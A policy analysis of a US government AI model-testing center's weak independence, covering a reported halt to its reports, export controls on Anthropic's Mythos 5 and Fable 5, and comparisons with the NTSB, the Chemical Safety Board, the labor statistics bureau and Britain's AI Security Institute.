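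The instruction divided the administration. Some officials saw it as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of testing, and they complained that the order had given a new group work the center was already doing. OpenAI had spoken to officials about preserving the center's power. David Sacks warned that overzealous testing, whoever ran it, could slow the release of new models. The White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but her published comments did not address the instruction.

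The stated reason for the halt was temporary, since the June order gave the agencies until the start of August. The White House finalized the voluntary framework for developers that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. As late as November, the Associated Press reported that the center had "stopped publishing its research".

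That description is somewhat too broad, because NIST released the center's draft guidance on uplift later that month. NIST has also disclosed the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. Officials may have made an exception for that model, or the halt may not have fully covered Chinese models. Either way, the public could still learn about weaknesses in a Chinese product while the center's findings on American products stayed private.

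Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. The government has still not explained this publicly. The committees that oversee NIST have a legal claim to an answer, because its director must keep them informed. A committee could ask for an assessment in confidence even if the White House did not want it published.

### Possible reasons for the halt

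There are at least three innocent explanations for the center's silence.

Developers' confidentiality explains why the center cannot publish everything it knows about an unreleased model, but not a halt to all model assessments. The center does not need DeepSeek's permission to report how its public models perform, and the 2024 reports show that American developers will sometimes agree to publication. OpenAI was also asking the government to strengthen the center.

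Security is a better explanation. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help attackers, and by June officials were much more worried about such attacks than a year earlier. They might reasonably have wanted time to decide which results to classify. But the center could have withheld the dangerous details and still published overall scores, as it had with DeepSeek. Security also explains a complete halt less well the longer it lasts.

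Lack of staff may also have slowed the center's reports. Writing for the public takes time, and the center lost its director in July and was not recruiting in September. But a staff shortage cannot explain why officials told the center to stop. NIST also assumed in its 2027 budget request that the existing staff would keep publishing.

Political direction is the explanation for the halt that best fits the evidence. Several people described the instruction to the Wall Street Journal, and the center's public output changed as they said it would. The officials may not have acted in bad faith, since they may have wanted security agencies to review findings before publication. The halt applied to assessments in general, and there is no evidence that the officials were trying to hide a particular result.

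### How Commerce restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A few days later, the administration had to make a decision on which the center's findings bore directly. Anthropic had developed Mythos 5, a model with strong cyberattack capabilities, and Fable 5, a version with safeguards for the general public. The government forced both offline for most of June. The main events were:

1. **Before the release.** Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organizations that would receive early access to Mythos, and the officials approved it. They later learned that about 50 more had received access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted to impose export controls, but other officials urged caution, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, a Washington Post report.
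2. **9 June.** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.
3. **11 June.** Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that a researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
4. **12 June.** Lutnick signed a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic could not identify foreign users quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone.
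5. **15 June.** Chris Fall, then the center's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.
6. **26 June.** Lutnick allowed a group of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5.
7. **30 June.** Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls, after the company had added new safeguards to Fable 5.

Lutnick did not need a finding from the center to act. His letter relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that foreign military intelligence services might obtain, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces both. Lawyers considered it novel to treat access to an AI model as an export.

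Much of this account is uncertain. The department did not publish the letter of 12 June, and *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cautioned that almost everything known about the dispute was secondhand, often from people with a stake in it. One report suggested that officials were also worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

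### What the center tested and who decided

According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the center's researchers also tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

If that is accurate, the center's view of the original safeguards was hard to reconcile with the emergency. But it is unclear when the researchers tested them. If they finished before 12 June, senior officials either did not see the result or gave more weight to Amazon's. They may instead have tested the safeguards during the negotiations that followed, too late to affect the original decision.

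A strong safeguard can also fail against one technique, so the center could have been right about Fable's safeguards in general while Amazon was right about the gap it had found. A full report would show which attacks the center tried, how often they succeeded and whether they included Amazon's. The only public information about the result is one sentence from a company that wanted to sell the model.

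It mattered more to the decision whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic said its later tests showed that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same security flaws, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. The center was well placed to check this independently, because it could use those models without special permission. It is unclear whether anyone asked it to do so before Lutnick signed the letter.

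The 24 hours of talks included Lutnick, Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays reporting by Politico, also names three White House aides, but nobody from the center. A White House official called the controls a "last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

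Lutnick legally made the decision, but he was not the main person behind it. The Washington Post reported that he had been largely left out of the earlier debate over Mythos and became involved because his department issues export controls. After Amazon's warning, officials concluded that they should ask Trump to authorize the controls. So even the secretary, who oversees the center, had limited influence until the White House needed his signature.

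The center probably played a larger part in ending the restrictions. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for the trusted partners (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Four days later he said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). The center's tests of the new safeguards were presumably part of that analysis.

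But Lutnick also had other reasons to lift the controls. Transformer reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, were pressing the department to reopen access. The center's result may have persuaded officials, or given them a technical justification for something they already wanted to do. Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

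The officials were entitled to reject the center's advice and to consider matters outside its expertise, such as whether Anthropic had handled the list of Mythos users honestly. But there is no evidence that they considered the center's findings before they acted. This is a failure to use the center's work, and it does not prove that anyone interfered with its science.

### Gold Eagle and other signs of influence

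The center's absence from the list of departments participating in Gold Eagle, the White House initiative on security flaws, is weak evidence that officials overlook it. The center does relevant work, testing how well models find and exploit these flaws. But a list of departments would not normally include every small office, and the center could be helping through the Commerce Department.

A national security memorandum from early June is slightly stronger evidence. According to the Wall Street Journal report, its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the center. Together with the June order, the memorandum suggests the White House was treating dangerous AI capabilities as a matter for intelligence and cyber agencies. The center's scientists could still contribute, but another agency would decide how to use their work.

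Like the US center, the UK AI Security Institute lacks regulatory powers, but it has found more ways to influence policy. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Transformer reported. Leung's two roles connect testers to the head of government, much as the proposed White House arrangements might. Such a connection could help or harm the testers' independent judgment, depending partly on whether they can still publish.

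### Limits from law, money and subordination

The center's weaknesses have different causes, and a remedy for one would leave others in place.

| Limit on the center | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Lutnick could change its mission by announcement | No statute |
| Developers can refuse a test | No law requires them to cooperate |
| A new assignment takes staff from an old one | Small budget |
| Officials could stop its reports and remove its announcement | Subordination |
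| Senior officials could decide on Fable without it | Subordination, and no legal right to take part |

If H.R. 9363, the House bill to codify the center, had been law since the start of 2026, with the center's budget and superiors unchanged, the halt would probably still have gone ahead. Fall could have used the bill's power to publish despite Cairncross's instruction, but Lutnick could then have replaced Fall.

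The bill might have made more difference to the Fable decision. Its clauses on interagency meetings and direct reports to the National Security Council would have given Fall a legal basis for insisting on a hearing and made it harder for officials to say later that the center's view had not reached them. But officials could still have argued that a day of urgent calls was not an interagency process.

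With as much money as the British institute but no other change, the center could have kept a cyber team ready for urgent work, tested Fable more thoroughly before its release and compared Amazon's technique with what other models could do. Officials who wanted an independent answer on 11 June might have had one by the next day, though they would still have been free not to ask. The center would have had more assessments to publish, but Cairncross could have stopped all of them with the same instruction.

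In the last case, a law would only protect the director from dismissal and let him publish without a superior's approval. Fall could then have ignored the June instruction. He could have continued reporting on Chinese models immediately, and on American models where the developers or the agreements allowed it. Congress and the public might have read the center's own account of Fable's safeguards instead of relying on Anthropic's.

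Lutnick could still have imposed the export controls, because his power to do so does not depend on the center. But if the center had found the original safeguards strong before 12 June and said so publicly, he would have had to explain why he disagreed. The protection might also have led White House officials to share less intelligence with the center, because they could not control what it published, and made developers slower to hand over models with their safeguards removed.

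## Whether statutes and protected budgets have kept other evaluators independent

Other public bodies that test, investigate or measure have protections that the center lacks. The National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the department it often criticizes, and the Chemical Safety Board has a detailed statute. The commissioner of labor statistics has a fixed term, and Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money and staff than the center. These protections have not stopped politicians from removing officials, withholding money or rewriting a mission. In June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to protect the head of an agency from dismissal.

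### Why Congress separated the NTSB from its department

The NTSB investigates all civil aviation accidents and the most serious ones on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent another accident, but it cannot order anyone to follow its advice.

The board began work in 1967 as part of the new Transportation Department. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so investigators sometimes had to blame another office under the same secretary. The 1966 act that created the department made the board independent of the secretary in its investigations, but the board still relied on the department for administrative support.

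Eight years later, Congress decided that this was not enough. In the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, it found that the board might criticize other agencies or their officials, and that an agency could do such work properly only if it was "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency". The board left the department on 1 April 1975, according to OpenTheBooks, a group that tracks public spending.

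Congress gave the board several other protections:

- **Access.** The board can subpoena witnesses and evidence and ask a court to enforce the subpoena.
- **Publication.** The board must publish a report on each accident it investigates.
- **Company secrets.** The board may release a trade secret to protect health and safety, after notifying the company and letting it comment.
- **A reply.** The secretary of transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting it.
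- **Membership.** The board has five members with five-year terms. The president may dismiss one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

The rule on trade secrets differs sharply from the codification bills, two of which would let the center release a company's information only with that company's consent.

### How the NTSB sends its budget request to Congress

Unlike NIST, the NTSB does not have to clear its budget request with the White House before Congress sees it. It follows a different procedure under 49 U.S.C. 1113(c), reproduced in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*:

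1. The board prepares its own estimate of what it needs.
2. When it sends the estimate to the president or the White House budget office (OMB), it must send Congress a copy at the same time.
3. No other official or agency may require the board to submit the estimate for approval, comment or review before Congress gets it.
4. The president can still propose a smaller sum in his budget, and Congress decides how much to provide.

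The same rule covers the board's testimony, its comments on bills and its proposals for new laws. If the board asked for $160 million and the president proposed $145 million, the appropriations committees would see the $15 million difference and could ask what the board would have spent it on. For the center, the committees see only the sum in the president's request.

The rule lets the board speak to Congress directly but does not guarantee it money. According to NTSB (2023), as of March 2023 the board's staff had stayed at about 400 since 1997, and it had received no major budget increase since the mid-1990s. President Biden then backed its full request for $145 million, and by fiscal 2025 Congress was providing that much.

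The board can also choose not to ask for more money than the White House wants. In its letter to Congress for fiscal 2026, the NTSB wrote that its submission "reflects the president's request" of $145 million, $3 million less than Congress had authorized. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) says the board sent that year's submission "in compliance with" OMB guidance. The law protects a board that disagrees with the president about money, but its leaders still have to be willing to disagree, and they may be less willing if he can dismiss them.

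### The removals at the NTSB

On 5 May 2025 the White House sent Alvin Brown, the board's Democratic vice chairman, a short email that ended his appointment immediately and gave no reason. His term was due to run until 31 December 2026, and he sued in June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*.

The White House dismissed a Republican member of the board, Todd Inman, in March 2026. Inman said he had received no explanation, according to Reuters' *Todd Inman* (2026). A White House spokesman later gave reasons, including that Inman had missed at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied the allegations and called his dismissal "a political hit job", Fortune (2026) reported.

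Trump filled Brown's seat with John DeLeeuw, an airline captain and safety manager whom the Senate confirmed in February 2026. Brown filed a second lawsuit, arguing that DeLeeuw was occupying his office unlawfully.

Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed both cases on 31 October. She accepted that Trump had broken the statutory limit on removal but held that the limit was unconstitutional, according to RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026). She reasoned that the board's members exercise executive power when they investigate accidents, coordinate disaster responses, help law enforcement and issue binding regulations. She also rejected Brown's claim that Trump had removed him because he is Black, though he may be able to refile it.

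No one has publicly tied either dismissal to a particular accident report. Inman had represented the board at the scenes of two major crashes, including the collision near Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025, but that is not evidence that anyone objected to his findings. The dismissals show that a member who angers the White House can no longer rely on the 1974 act to keep the job.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

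Friedrich was applying *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June. In March 2025 Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency. He did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct, which the law required for dismissal. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

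The Court ruled for Trump, 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who is accountable to voters. Officials who use part of that power must answer to him, so he must be able to remove them at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and the majority considered these powers clearly executive.

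The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners and, by extension, the members of many other boards from being fired at will by the president. The majority left room for such protection only by observing that an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" need not be under the president's removal power.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, found the history much less clear than the majority did. The Constitution does not mention the removal of executive officials except by impeachment, and Congress had been creating protected commissions since 1887. She also predicted "chaos" as courts work out which other officials the ruling covers.

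It soon affected other agencies. A week later, a former member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission dropped her lawsuit (Olson and Savage, *Ex-civil rights agency commissioner fired by Trump drops lawsuit*, 2026). In September an appeals court upheld the removal of three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which tests and recalls dangerous products. They had voted to keep representatives of Trump's cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency, out of the building (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026).

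The Federal Reserve is the main exception so far. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the protection for Fed governors because of the central bank's distinct history. It also found that the administration had not given Lisa Cook, the governor Trump tried to dismiss, a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). A testing center set up in 2023 has no comparable history.

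### Whether Congress could still protect the center's director

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect members of commissions that use executive power from being removed without cause.

One question is whether testing AI models counts as executive power. The majority did not fully define the term, but it wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". The center cannot order a company to do anything. According to the National Law Review, an appeals court had suggested in December 2025 that *Humphrey's Executor* might protect "only agencies with purely advisory functions", such as the Commission on Civil Rights. If that exception survives, a center that only tests and advises could reasonably claim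 it.

But Friedrich's ruling counts against this argument. The NTSB's recommendations are advisory too, and Brown's lawyers at Democracy Forward (2025) had argued that Congress may protect expert boards that lack substantial executive power. Friedrich is only one trial judge, and she could point to NTSB powers that the center lacks, such as issuing regulations. But the center signs agreements and spends public money, and a court might consider that enough.

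The director's lower rank may also make a difference. The commissioners in *Slaughter* answered directly to the president, whereas the center's director reports to an official below the president. The Constitution lets Congress authorize department heads to appoint such "inferior officers", and the Court has twice allowed Congress to limit the removal of some of them. *Slaughter* did not explicitly address inferior officers. *A President Unbound*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, argues that the ruling effectively overturned more cases than the one it named, so these older decisions may not last.

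Before *Slaughter*, the Court had described the exception as covering inferior officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority". The center's director manages staff, money and agreements, so he fits that description poorly. A chief scientist whose only job was to certify test results would fit it better, so Congress might have a stronger case for protecting that person than for protecting the director.

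*Slaughter* also makes it harder for Congress to give the center legal powers and still protect its director from dismissal. If Congress let the center demand models or license auditors, as the Obernolte-Trahan draft proposes, the director would clearly be using executive power and could probably be dismissed at will. Congress might be able to protect the director if the center remained purely advisory, but companies could still refuse its tests.

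The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can also require Senate confirmation, set a quorum or demand more than a simple majority for decisions. It adds that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies carry out their work. Congress could, for instance, require the center to publish a summary of each completed test within 60 days.

A rule that bars superiors from reading the summary first would be more vulnerable. In 1982 Justice Department lawyers objected to a law that would have sent FAA budget information straight to Congress, because it interfered with the president's supervision of his subordinates. After *Slaughter*, an administration could make that objection more confidently.

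### The Chemical Safety Board's years without money

Congress established the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990 to investigate explosions and toxic leaks at industrial plants. It modeled the board on the NTSB.

The board's statute gives it most of the protections that the center's supporters could ask for. The board has five Senate-confirmed members and must send its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time. No federal agency may review its reports before publication, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the Labor Department must answer its recommendations in writing within 180 days.

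For the next seven years, the board investigated no accidents because it had no operating money. President Clinton's administration preferred to leave the work to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Labor Department, even though Congress wanted a board that could examine whether those agencies' rules were adequate. The rule against reviewing the board's reports had no effect because the board had no money for staff to write them.

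Congress then gave the board $4 million for fiscal 1998, and the board opened in January 1998. Because the board was already codified, Congress did not need to pass another law to establish it or argue again about its powers. The center is not codified, so if Congress stopped funding it and later changed its mind, the money would go to NIST, and the department could decide whether to have a center.

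The statute helped again when Trump proposed eliminating the board in all four budgets of his first term. He could not abolish it himself, and Congress funded it every year. In 2025 he again asked Congress to end its funding, with a plan to close the board by the end of September 2026.

It was easier for a president to deprive the board of members than of money, because a president can leave seats empty. From May 2020 until early 2022, under both Trump and Biden, the board had one member instead of five. Investigators kept working, but one person held the only vote on their reports. A board is usually harder to interfere with because an official has to influence several people, but a board with one member loses that protection.

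### The dismissal of the labor statistics commissioner

The Bureau of Labor Statistics resembles the center more closely than the two boards do. It is part of a cabinet department, regulates nobody, and mainly produces measurements. The president appoints its commissioner to a four-year term, subject to Senate confirmation.

On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the numbers had been "rigged". The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 in January 2024, and she had more than two years left in her term.

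Her term gave her no legal protection. Under 29 U.S.C. 3, the commissioner serves for four years "unless sooner removed", and the law does not require a reason for removal. Even without those words, the president probably could have removed her, because the Supreme Court held in *Parsons v. United States* (1897) that a president could dismiss a federal prosecutor before the end of a four-year term. A fixed term mainly sets when an official's job ends. It can also help an official stay on under a new president, but only if that president follows the custom.

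The figures themselves were better protected. Career staff compile them from surveys of employers and households, using published methods, and the commissioner normally sees them only when they are final. A government-wide directive requires the bureau to announce release dates far in advance, so an official could not hold back a bad report without the public noticing.

On 5 September, five weeks after the dismissal, the bureau reported 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June's figure to a loss of 13,000. The acting commissioner, a longtime civil servant, published numbers that were worse for Trump than the ones he fired McEntarfer over. This is good evidence that routine can protect a measurement when the agency's head has no protection from dismissal, though one report cannot show how staff would behave after years of pressure.

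The need for Senate confirmation also mattered. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. Economists of both parties criticized the choice, and the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September. The commerce secretary could appoint a critic of AI testing to run the center without Senate confirmation.

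The center could copy some of the bureau's routine without a new law, by publishing its methods before a test and announcing when a report will appear. This would be harder for the center than for the bureau because model releases follow no calendar and each new model may need new tests. The department could also withdraw such a policy as easily as it adopted it, and the center's reports would still lack an audience like the investors and employers who notice at once when a jobs report is late.

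### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has no statute of its own either. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose minister sits in the cabinet. The institute has more money and staff than the center, which should make it much freer if independence depended on those alone.

The institute publishes more. It has released evaluations of individual models, research papers and, in December 2025, a *Frontier AI Trends Report* based on two years of testing. It also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, so outsiders can examine and reuse part of its method. It withholds some results because they are dangerous or come from confidential work with developers.

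The institute also advises other parts of government, and Transformer reported that its work feeds into regulation. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. These connections will last only as long as ministers want the advice.

Ministers have also changed the institute's mission without asking Parliament. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. He told it to concentrate on security threats and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Lutnick made a very similar change to the American center less than four months later. The British institute had a larger budget than the center but no more say over its name or mission.

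General law gives the institute's staff some protection. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to choose most civil servants on merit through fair and open competition, which limits a minister's ability to fill the institute with allies. But British officials still serve the government of the day, and a minister could cut the institute's budget or withhold a report.

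No British minister is publicly known to have stopped the institute's assessments the way American officials stopped the center's. The institute's larger budget may help indirectly, because a respected institute with many reports is harder to silence. But British ministers have also had less reason to interfere, since most of the leading developers are American and a bad result is less likely to embarrass a national champion. The institute's independence has not yet faced a test like the dispute over Anthropic's Fable.

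### What studies of agency design have found

Four cases cannot show how often these protections work, and political scientists have looked for patterns across many more agencies.

Jennifer Selin's *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015) questions the usual division between cabinet departments and independent commissions. Selin recorded 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies, such as how their leaders are appointed and whether the White House reviews their budgets or rules. She then used a statistical model to estimate independence, which can't be observed directly, from those features.

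The features fell along two dimensions. One is how far the law limits politicians' choice of an agency's decision makers, for example through fixed terms or party balance. The other is how far it limits political review of what the agency does. An agency can score high on one and low on the other. The NTSB's statute includes protections of both kinds, while the center would score near the bottom on both dimensions.

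Selin measured the law as written, so her scores don't measure whether officials obeyed or evaded it. *Slaughter* has also reduced the value of some features she counted. Her second dimension, limits on review of an agency's work, may now matter more because Congress can limit that review more freely than it can limit the removal of the agency's leaders.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis tracked US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and estimated what made each more likely to end in a given year. About 62% had ended by 1997, contrary to the common belief that government agencies almost never end. Changes in political control were among the main causes, with agencies at greater risk when people who had opposed their creation came to power.

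William Howell and Lewis, in *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), compared agencies that Congress created with those that presidents and their departments created on their own. The executive branch had created more than half of the agencies they studied, and these were generally less insulated from presidential control. The center fits this pattern closely, since a department created it under one president and reshaped it under the next.

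These results are consistent with statutes protecting agencies, but they do not prove it. Congress is more likely to write strong protections for agencies that already have powerful supporters, and those supporters may be the reason the agencies survive. The Chemical Safety Board had the same statute in 1995 and 2000, but it investigated accidents only after its supporters in Congress had secured funding.

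### Which protection prevents which interference

The table matches each kind of interference to the protection most likely to prevent it.

| Interference or weakness | Most useful protection | Evidence | How officials can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secretary closes the office | A statute that establishes it | Trump could not abolish the Chemical Safety Board alone | Give it no money or leave its top posts empty |
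| Officials cut its budget request before Congress sees it | A copy sent to Congress at the same time | The NTSB has this right | Persuade its head to ask for less |
| The department spends its money elsewhere | A minimum sum in the appropriations act | *Lincoln v. Vigil* lets agencies divide a lump sum | Delay the spending |
| Officials hold back a result | A duty to publish by a set date, without prior approval | The labor bureau kept publishing after its head's dismissal | Classify the result or replace the head |
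| A president dismisses the head over a result | For-cause protection, if the post has no executive power | Courts have refused to enforce it for the FTC and the NTSB | Argue that the post is executive |
| A secretary appoints a compliant successor | Senate confirmation | Trump withdrew Antoni's nomination | Use an acting head |
| Decision makers ignore a finding | A duty to answer in writing | The transportation secretary must answer the NTSB within 90 days | Reject the finding and give reasons |
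| A developer refuses a test | Power to demand evidence | The NTSB can issue subpoenas | Leave the power unused |
| The office has too few testers | A larger budget | The UK institute has more staff and publishes more | Assign the staff to other work |

Moving the center to another department would not by itself provide any of these protections. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Departments of Energy, State or War, according to Transformer, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety testing. The center might do better work at the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and weapons experts, but the energy secretary could still dismiss the director or withhold a report.

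A duty to publish would need an exception for dangerous details. Congress could let officials classify these details while requiring the center to disclose that it had tested a model, what kinds of risk it had examined and whether it had found a serious problem. It could also require the full report to go to the intelligence committees, which could check whether officials had classified too much.
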